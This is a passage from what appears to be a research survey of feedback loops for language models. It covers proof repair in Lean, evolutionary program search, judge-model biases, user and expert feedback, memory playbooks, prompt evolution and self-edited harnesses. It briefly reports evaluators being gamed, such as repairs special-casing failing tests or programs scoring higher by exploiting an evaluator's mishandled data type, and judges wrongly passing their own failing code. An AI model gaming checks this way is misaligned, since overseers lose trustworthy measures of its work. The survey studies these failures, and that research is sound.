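The researchers tested the parts of this system on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a set of theorems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. Without the loop, each model tested solved about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts per problem. Showing Claude Opus 4.5 its last attempt and Lean's response produced the largest gain of any component. The model's own notes produced the next largest gain, and search tools added less. The full system, with a larger reasoning budget, proved 54.7% of the whole benchmark.

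This comparison adds the failed proof and the error message together. Li and Li (2026) separated them in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They took one failed proof for each of a set of hard competition problems and gave two smaller models four more attempts with different information in the prompt. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| Added to the problem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
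|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proofs, but not when shown a failed proof of another theorem. Verma's experiment had the same pattern. For Qwen, adding the error message restored performance to the level of a fresh attempt, but no higher. This recovery came mainly on proofs written in the obsolete syntax of Lean 3. When the prompt left out the failed proof, a correct error message did not help measurably more than one from a different problem.

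Fresh attempts also did better in longer runs. On 11 problems per model with 64 attempts each, Qwen solved 44.5% with the full repair history and 62.8% by starting afresh, though with so few problems this gap could be chance. DeepSeek-Prover solved 24.5% with the history and 75.3% afresh, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. The histories also made repair prompts much longer, averaging more than 9,000 tokens against fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt. At equal token budgets, repair had no advantage under any of the token-counting methods the researchers tried.

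In Requena and colleagues' experiment, fresh attempts were a much weaker baseline because they nearly always failed on PutnamBench. Claude Opus 4.5 is also a stronger model than Qwen, and it could reason at length and keep notes, while Li and Li turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Systems such as *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) and *OProver* (2026) go further by training a model to use Lean's messages.

A loop can also repair single steps during a proof search. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), one small model proposed steps and another repaired the ones that Lean rejected. With one proposal at each point, allowing one repair raised the share of 1,990 theorems proved from 7.1% to 9.0%, and the average time only from 29.7 to 30.3 seconds. With five proposals, one repair raised the share from 29.9% to 33.5%, but the time rose from 116 to 192 seconds. Eight proposals without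 repair proved 34.8% in 201 seconds, so with about that much time, adding proposals worked slightly better than adding repair.

Lean's messages are best at exposing local mistakes. *MathAdv* (2026) found that feedback helped models fix syntax errors, but failures then often shifted to misapplied theorems and unfinished arguments. The messages did not reliably help models correct a wrong approach, and neither did the test results in Arimbur's study.

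### Evolutionary program search

In each loop so far, an answer either meets a target or misses it. Some problems have only a score to maximize. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs that score well on such problems.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator that runs each candidate program and gives it a numerical score. The system keeps a database of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system samples from this database to build a prompt, which a language model uses to write changes to the code. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the best correct ones enter the database and can appear in later prompts. To avoid collecting many versions of one idea, the system also preserves variety, for example by evolving separate groups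 or keeping programs of different lengths. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of the evolved programs were search procedures, so one computationally intensive call to the model could produce a procedure that tried many candidate solutions with little computation.

AlphaEvolve has worked on the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres. The evaluator can check such an arrangement mechanically, regardless of how the program found it.

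It is less clear how much of this success comes from evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first drew independent programs from a model and kept the best. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the researchers compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind, and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem.

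Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. On the kissing number problem, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so the contribution of its selection procedure can't be determined from this gap. ShinkaEvolve was also run only once per problem.

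Changing how the problem was formulated improved the bound more than changing the search method did. For the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All three methods in the comparison also reached 0.3521 with the original human-chosen formulation, and they reached 0.3482 after the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions.

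A language model may not always be needed. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) searched for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A conventional genetic algorithm, which makes random changes without a language model, found codes that together stored 1,037 units of quantum information in 14,000 evaluations. The model-guided search found codes that stored 704 units and used 213,000 evaluations. However, these totals don't reflect how well the codes protect the information, which only the model-guided search was optimizing.

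### What deterministic checks leave unchecked

Olausson and colleagues, Arimbur and Verma all judged final programs with the same tests that supplied the feedback. A repair that only special-cased a failing input could therefore count as a success. A model writing a fresh program can't do this, because it never sees the test output. This biases the comparisons somewhat towards repair, so repair's failure to win consistently is stronger evidence against an advantage for repair. Where the tests are incomplete, false passes also limit how much extra attempts of either kind can help.

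In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a text could meet its word count by dropping half its argument, as long as it kept the required phrases. The researchers did not measure meaning or quality, so GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate of 99.8% reflects only how well it followed the rules.

A score from a program can also be less exact than it looks. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), many evaluations ran in parallel on the same hardware, which made the scores noisy. Rerunning the algorithms afterwards sometimes changed their ranking. The search for quantum codes relied on an estimate of how many errors each code could withstand, and exact calculations later showed the estimate was too high. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's programs have sometimes scored higher by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator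 handled incorrectly.

Proof checkers avoid these problems, but they check only the statement they receive. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the median function from the first section is correct, and writes a plausible specification requiring that at least half the values be no larger than the result and at least half be no smaller. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, this allows any number from 2 to 3, so Lean could accept a proof that the faulty first version, which returned 3, is correct. Requena and colleagues use a second model to make sure that the theorem stays the same during the loop, but this does not help if the theorem was wrong from the start.

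*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents using Lean's feedback proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for verifying programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark came with its specifications already written, so it is still unclear how much of that success would carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification first.

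## Experiments with judge models and human feedback

A program can count the words in a legal essay, but it cannot tell whether the essay applies the right rule to the facts. Work like this needs a judge model or a person as its evaluator. A typical loop with a judge model has five steps:

1. The developer writes a rubric, with items such as "states the rule on breach of contract" and "answers the strongest counterargument".
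2. The generator writes a draft.
3. The judge reads the task, the rubric and the draft, and gives a verdict. This can be a score, a yes or no on each rubric item, or a choice between this draft and an earlier one.
4. The judge writes a critique, for example that the essay never mentions the counterargument.
5. The generator revises the draft, and the judge assesses the new version.

Two experiments gave the critic information that it would normally lack, to test how well models revise when the feedback is good.

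### Feedback from the grading checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays from the California bar exam, humanities questions and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the checklist questions and considered 96% of them appropriate.

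GPT-4.1 graded each answer, and an answer passed only if it met every item. In unguided revision, the model saw its previous answer and decided whether to change it. In guided revision, it also received the items it had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, unguided | Fifth answer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
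| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Much of the gain from guided revision came from knowing the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist but wasn't told which items its answer had met. It could have used the same checklist to write a better first answer, so Kamoi and colleagues' objection about unfair first prompts applies here too. When models received only half of the items, they fixed most of those and made little progress on the rest.

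The guided scores are therefore close to an upper limit on what a judge can contribute. Most checklists come from reference answers, so a checklist item may also reveal part of the answer. A judge without the checklist has to work out what is missing, and Yen and colleagues found no measurable benefit from critics that had to do this.

### Critics that know the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Jiang, Liu and colleagues who ran the exact-length tests) gave the critic the correct answer but kept it from the generator. After each wrong answer, the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a critique using the correct answer and a full solution if there was one. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the critique. The generator then tried again with access to all its earlier attempts and critiques, for up to ten rounds.

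These critiques helped much more than feedback that only marked the answer wrong. They raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy from about 47% to 73% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 86% to 97% on graduate-level science questions. But every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by following all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models ended 15% to 25% short, a gap of a handful of questions, since the competition has only 30 problems.

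The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong by cause of failure. On a broad multiple-choice test, 28% to 31% of these failures involved a poor critique. In 63% to 65%, the critique was clear and accurate but Claude did not act on it correctly. On AIME, all the remaining failures came from not acting correctly on a clear and accurate critique. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

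Jiang and colleagues tested several possible reasons why some errors persist. Models that were more confident in their first answer did not improve less. Neither familiarity with the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist. Different models also kept getting different questions wrong. Because the tests looked for correlations, they make these causes less likely but don't rule them out, although the paper describes them as ruled out.

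The paper's term for the remaining failures, "feedback resistance", is also too broad, because it covers both models that understand a critique but cannot do the calculation and models that ignore the critique. Inability seems the more likely explanation for failures on an invented form of five-digit multiplication, where no model exceeded 20% accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, however, models often repeated the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

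These results are compatible with the near-perfect guided scores in *RefineBench*, because a checklist item can state what the answer must contain, while these critiques had to leave the answer out.

### Written comparisons or a single number

An evaluator often knows much more than its verdict conveys. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a taster who likes a cake's ganache and wants more cherries but records only "4/5", so the baker learns nothing about the cherries.

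In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) built a loop that stores the best version found so far and all earlier feedback. A model uses both to propose a new version. The evaluator compares the new version with the stored one, chooses one, and explains why it is better and what to improve. The loop adds this explanation to the stored feedback even if the new version loses.

Their most informative experiment was the design of drug-like molecules that bind to a given protein. A simulator predicted the strength of binding, and a formula combined it with a measure of drug-likeness from 0 to 1:

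score = binding − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

One candidate had a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, so it scored 5.04. It scored better than the heart drug metoprolol, which had values of 7.1 and 0.714 and scored 4.24. The scores don't show how to improve the candidate, but the detailed feedback shows that it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps metoprolol attach to the protein, so a chemist could try adding one.

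The researchers ran the loop on six proteins and varied the feedback:

| Feedback | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Full written feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None (independent attempts, best one kept) | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

With only the verdict, the loop did barely better than independent attempts, and explanations of the wrong molecules made its results worse. With full feedback, the loop beat the best specialised optimiser in the comparison, which averaged 9.46. Stanford AI Lab reports that the loop needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than a reinforcement learning method.

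This is good evidence that detailed feedback helps, but it doesn't show that words work better than numbers, because the written feedback included calculated chemical properties and similar compounds from databases, which the bare verdict lacked. A table with the same information might have worked just as well.

The loop's tolerance of bad feedback is also less certain than the paper suggests. For one protein, the score fell from 10.19 to 8.16 when a quarter of the explanations were shuffled, but only to 8.75 when half were. More shuffling should not improve the score, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

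In a second experiment, the loop improved drawings written as code, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. After five rounds, the loop's drawings won at least half of the comparisons for every subject and style, even against drawings from a model given the judge's full rubric. Because GPT-5-mini's judgments guided the loop, the higher score doesn't show that people would prefer the drawings.

### A fresh context or a second model

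A developer can run the judge in a new conversation, so that it sees the draft but not the exchange that produced it. One reason is that models often overlook mistakes in their own replies. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning, placing the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply.

Tsui defines the blind spot as the relative drop in successful corrections. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in user messages and 40% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the errors. However, most of these errors were planted. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

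In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read arguments against their answers. On average, they changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when a label attributed the argument to their own earlier reasoning. This and the previous result suggest that models give extra weight to text they take to be their own.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in a fresh conversation with reviews in the original one, using 30 programs, documents and scripts with 150 planted errors. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6% and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh review.

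A different model may know things that the generator doesn't, but it can also introduce its own errors. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, reading the other model's worked solutions greatly improved Mistral's accuracy but reduced Llama's, which was much higher to begin with. A developer could have predicted this harm from correction and corruption rates measured on earlier problems, which showed that Mistral's solutions would lower Llama's accuracy at every level of difficulty. Withholding those solutions avoided an average loss of 20 percentage points on new problems.

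The code experiment shows the same risk. Llama broke more working programs when it also read material from Mistral. Of the 357 programs, 83 broke only with the extra material and 11 only without it. But every program worked at the start, so the experiment could not measure how many faulty programs the material would have helped fix.

### Position and length

Changing the order of the answers can change a judge's choice. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write four answers to each of 200 school mathematics problems and had Qwen 2.5 choose one. Qwen then chose again from the same answers in a shuffled order. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were right.

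| The four answers | Problems | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 91 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Different, but none better than the first | 81 | 71.6 | 59.3 |
| First one wrong, at least one other right | 28 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| All problems | 200 | 79.5 | 77.0 |

Qwen, the judge, chose the first answer 79% of the time in the original order and 67.5% of the time after shuffling. After shuffling, it chose the answer that had originally come first only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. The net loss of five right answers could be chance, but it combines larger effects in opposite directions. In the original order, Qwen often kept right answers only because they came first.

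A simple precaution is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and accept a choice only if it is the same both times. Lee, Boen and Finn did this when comparing drawings.

Length also affects verdicts. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors and rank all the answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can be more complete. The planned review by physicians, which could help separate completeness from bias, was unfinished.

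### Judges and their own answers

Ansari and colleagues also used these rankings to test whether judges favour their own work. Because a model may rank its own answer first when that answer is the best, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. With names hidden, the models placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B. Showing the names reduced the average difference by 0.09 positions, so hiding them is not an effective remedy.

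Judge models can favor their own work even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether code would pass tests with known results. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code that it had written as failing code from an unrelated model. The bias was much weaker on simple formatting instructions, where it was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges. Asking judges to choose between two answers produced more bias than asking for a separate verdict on each. Using a panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

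Judge models may sometimes favor their own answers because they repeat their mistakes, not because they prefer their own work. A model that misreads a problem while writing code is likely to misread it again while judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with their verdicts on other models' answers to questions the judges found hard. After this comparison, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

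In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 and then score the sets. The models showed no overall preference for their own unlabelled sets, after excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores and adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges. However, sets averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen them.

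The results of the two experiments with labels do not conflict, because Ansari and colleagues showed the judge model names, while Chae and colleagues told it that the work was its own. Developers should avoid telling a judge that it is evaluating its own work, but they also need a judge whose mistakes differ from the generator's. Otherwise the judge will tend to accept the generator's most likely errors, and training on its verdicts could reinforce those errors.

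### Feedback from users

People can express wishes that no rubric contains, but it is harder to measure whether their feedback helps. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints and corrections from real conversations and had two models revise the answers with and without that feedback. They excluded feedback that applied to only one user, such as a follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan. They also planted errors in good answers and generated feedback that explained how to fix them. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model fixed.

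| Model and feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real | 26 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, generated | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, generated | 42.7 | 77.9 |

The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. A judge model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. The judge also graded revisions against the same feedback that one of the two versions had received, which favours that version.

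The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall, without showing it the feedback. They looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For planted errors, the judge chose that revision in 80.9% of cases when Qwen had written both, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real feedback, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge could declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than chance. Even so, a loop that keeps whichever version a judge prefers could discard a correction the user explicitly requested.

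### Feedback from experts

Experts usually give feedback as comments, which the model has to interpret and apply. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, describe three ways this fails: the model ignores the comment, damages parts that were right, or makes the correction but introduces new errors later. They propose that the expert edit the draft directly and delete whatever depends on the mistake. The model then continues from the corrected text.

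Most of their experiments replaced the expert with a model that had access to the right answer. After nine rounds on hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 55.0% to 86.2% with comments and to 92.8% with direct edits. On graduate-level science questions, Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 5.6% to 27.0% with comments and to 53.2% with edits. Gemma still reached 51.6% when it received the edited draft as a new message with the old conversation in view, so most of the extra gain came from the edit itself. On the mathematics problems, the edited draft helped Qwen more than comments did only when the old text was also removed. That result fits the anchoring that Verma and Li and Li found when models saw their own failed work.

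These models were small, and someone who edits a draft does part of the work that a comment leaves to the model. In a separate study, domain experts who revised summaries reported that direct edits were less tiring and more satisfying than comments, but they rated a combination of the two highest.

### Model critiques for human reviewers

A judge model can also advise a person who makes the final decision. According to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), researchers used a language model at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, to detect vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in reviews. The paper's feasibility study suggests that a detailed AI critique of a submission can cover many issues but also influences which ones people focus on. If a critique lists six small faults and misses a flawed control group, the reviewer may spend the available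 time on the small faults.

Helping people check a system is especially hard when the system is usually right. In one of the studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants researched the claims in long answers from GPT-4. One group also received research guidance from GPT-4, so the same model wrote the answers and influenced how people checked them. The paper concludes that giving reviewers meaningful help under these conditions is difficult. A reviewer who expects the answer to be right has little reason to look beyond what the guidance suggests, and the guidance may miss an error that GPT-4 made in the answer.

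## Experiments on lessons kept in memory, prompts and harnesses

The feedback in the last three sections helped with one task and disappeared when the conversation ended. An agent can also keep what it learned as text and use it on later tasks, without any change to the model's weights. This takes six steps, shown here with the median function from the first section:

1. Run. The agent writes the function.
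2. Evaluate. A unit test fails on a list of even length.
3. Write a lesson. A model reads the record of the run and the test result, and writes "check lists of even length".
4. Store. The harness adds this line to a memory file or to the prompt.
5. Retrieve. A week later the programmer asks for a function that computes quartiles. The harness searches the memory for lessons from similar tasks, or puts the whole file in the prompt.
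6. Apply. The agent tries an even-length list before it submits the new code.

The lesson has transferred only if the agent does better on the quartile function, since a better second attempt at the median function could come from remembering that one answer.

### Retrying the same task

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this loop in *Reflexion*. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent restarts the task with up to three of these reflections in its prompt.

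In one Reflexion experiment, an agent in a simulated household had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, then looked for the lamp on desk 2 and failed. The agent wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went straight there. The note worked because the room was the same, and it would be useless in another house. Reflexion's results are therefore evidence about retries, not about transfer to new tasks.

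Agents that retried household tasks using their reflections completed 130 of 134 within 12 trials, about 22 percentage points more than agents that started over without them. On a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% when it tested its programs with unit tests it had written. On another set, its score fell from 80% to 77%, because 16% of the programs that passed its own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first set. In a simulated online shop, the agent showed no improvement after four trials, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

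Both the tests and the reflections seem to matter. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with both. Its score stayed at 60% with tests alone. It fell to 52% with reflections alone, because GPT-4 could not identify programs that were already correct and kept editing them. The gain and the drop are each four problems, and the baseline was a single attempt rather than repeated sampling.

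Even on the same task, a lesson doesn't always last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave an agent the same command-line tasks three times, with up to two attempts each time. Of the mistakes it repaired with written lessons, 76.9% stayed repaired at the second encounter and 67.3% at the third. For an agent that only retried, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%, which shows how many apparent repairs were lucky attempts.

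### A growing playbook

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, collects lessons for use on other tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, store them as a playbook of short, numbered entries. One model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt, and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, and works out what went right and wrong.
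3. The curator turns these findings into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds the entries, updates each old entry's counts of helpful and harmful uses, and removes near-duplicates.

Step 4 prevents a failure the researchers saw when a model rewrote its whole memory after every task. In one run, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shortened the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

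The main tests used two sets of financial questions and AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, built its playbook on training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks.

| Method | AppWorld average | Finance average |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Training examples in the prompt | 46.0% | 69.6% |
| ACE with correct answers to the training tasks | 59.4% | 81.9% |
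| ACE without correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |

ACE needed the answers less on AppWorld because code there either runs or returns an error, which gives it an outside signal. One of the financial tasks, labeling items in company reports with one of 139 tags, has no such signal because a wrong tag produces no error message. When ACE learned from the test examples as it went, without answers, accuracy on this task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With answers, it rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. The harness scored each example before learning from it, so no example could benefit from its own feedback.

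Building a playbook this way is fairly cheap. On the tagging task, tokens cost $2.90 with ACE, compared with $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory method that rewrites its notes. A long playbook makes every later prompt longer, but in a test with GPT-5.1, the provider had already processed and cached 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut input costs by 82.6%.

*Retrieval over ACE Playbooks* (2026) found that giving the agent only the relevant playbook entries can help or harm its performance, depending on the playbook. With a playbook from two passes through the training tasks, selecting entries lowered the completion rate on AppWorld tasks by 7.7 percentage points. With a rougher playbook from a single pass, it raised the rate by 1.8 points overall and by 7.9 points on the hardest tasks. Selection seems to help when the playbook contains a lot of noise, and otherwise to remove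 useful entries.

### Lessons from runs the agent judges itself

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from Google and university researchers, uses neither correct answers nor test results. The agent starts with an empty memory bank and works through the tasks one at a time. Before attempting each task, it retrieves lessons from similar earlier ones. A judge model then decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a model writes down the strategy that worked or, after a failure, what to avoid.

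The table shows success rates on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The middle column shows results for Agent Workflow Memory, which stores only routines from successful runs.

| Model | No memory | Workflow memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

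On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. The agents also needed fewer steps per task. On WebArena, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 8.3 steps instead of 9.7, though this count excludes the calls that judge each run and write the lessons.

On the shopping tasks, memory also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more than resampling did. With one attempt and no memory, the model succeeded 39.0% of the time. Choosing the best of five attempts raised this to 42.2%, while adding memory to a single attempt raised it to 49.7%. Using memory with five attempts, which also let the model compare several runs when writing each lesson, raised it to 55.1%.

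The evidence that these lessons carry over to very different tasks is much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues point to gains on tasks that span several websites, but each model solved only one or two more of the 29 such tasks. In another benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash's task completion rate on websites from unfamiliar domains rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The judge model was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs, but its errors mattered little. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with simulated ones that were right 70% to 90% of the time, the agent's success rate hardly changed, although perfect verdicts worked best. A wrong label often does no harm, perhaps because a failed run can still contain a useful way to find an order page.

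### Prompts that evolve from written feedback

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, produces a better prompt instead of a collection of lessons. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the search:

1. A developer supplies a simple prompt, a set of tasks, and an evaluator that returns text as well as a score, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements. GEPA reserves some of the tasks for validation.
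2. GEPA chooses a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the developer's prompt, and runs it on a few training tasks.
3. A model reads the prompt, the records of the runs, the scores and the written feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score rises, it tests the prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

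To choose a prompt to rewrite in step 2, GEPA finds the prompts that score highest on each validation task, discards those that another prompt dominates, and picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. A search that always rewrites the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck on one idea. With Qwen3 8B, that rule raised the average score over four benchmarks from 48.8% to 54.9%, while GEPA's method raised it to 61.3%.

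One of the prompts controlled the second search in a system that answers questions using several documents. The original was only a request for a search query. The evolved version contained an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

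Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. These are the test results for Qwen3 8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
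| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

The largest gains came where the original prompt lacked a procedure, as in the search example. Written advice helped less in mathematics, where the model presumably lacked skill more than instructions. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the six-benchmark average from 53.0% to 65.2%. Prompts that GEPA evolved on the much weaker Qwen model still raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0%, so most of the advice was not specific to one model.

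The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This figure compares GRPO's full budget of 24,000 runs with the 678 that GEPA took to find its best prompt on one benchmark. GEPA's full budgets were 1,839 to 7,051 runs, so a fairer figure is 3 to 13 times fewer. GEPA used most of those runs for validation.

ACE's developers also ran GEPA on AppWorld. GEPA raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 42.4% to 46.4%, compared with 59.4% for ACE. It took 1,434 runs and 15 hours, while ACE took 357 runs and under three hours. An agent that has to know many details of many apps probably benefits more from a long list of facts than from one compact prompt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect short instructions to work better on questions that need only a general search strategy.

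Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that left the task unchanged but made GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics. The winning prompt added trivia about honey and dolphins and cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. Wahi's warning that one added line can change behaviour a lot applies to accidental additions too.

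### Harnesses that models edit

A harness has more parts to change than a prompt. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model edit the instructions, tools and control rules of its own harness. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each meant to fix one kind of failure. The system tests every edit on those tasks and on a held-out set that the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

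The retained edits were ordinary and specific to each model. MiniMax M2.5 tended to get stuck in long loops of tool calls and to finish without the required output file, so its new harness included instructions to create the file early and change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5's harness gained a rule against rerunning a failed command unchanged. The table shows pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before and after the edits.

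| Model | Tasks used to propose edits | "Held-out" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

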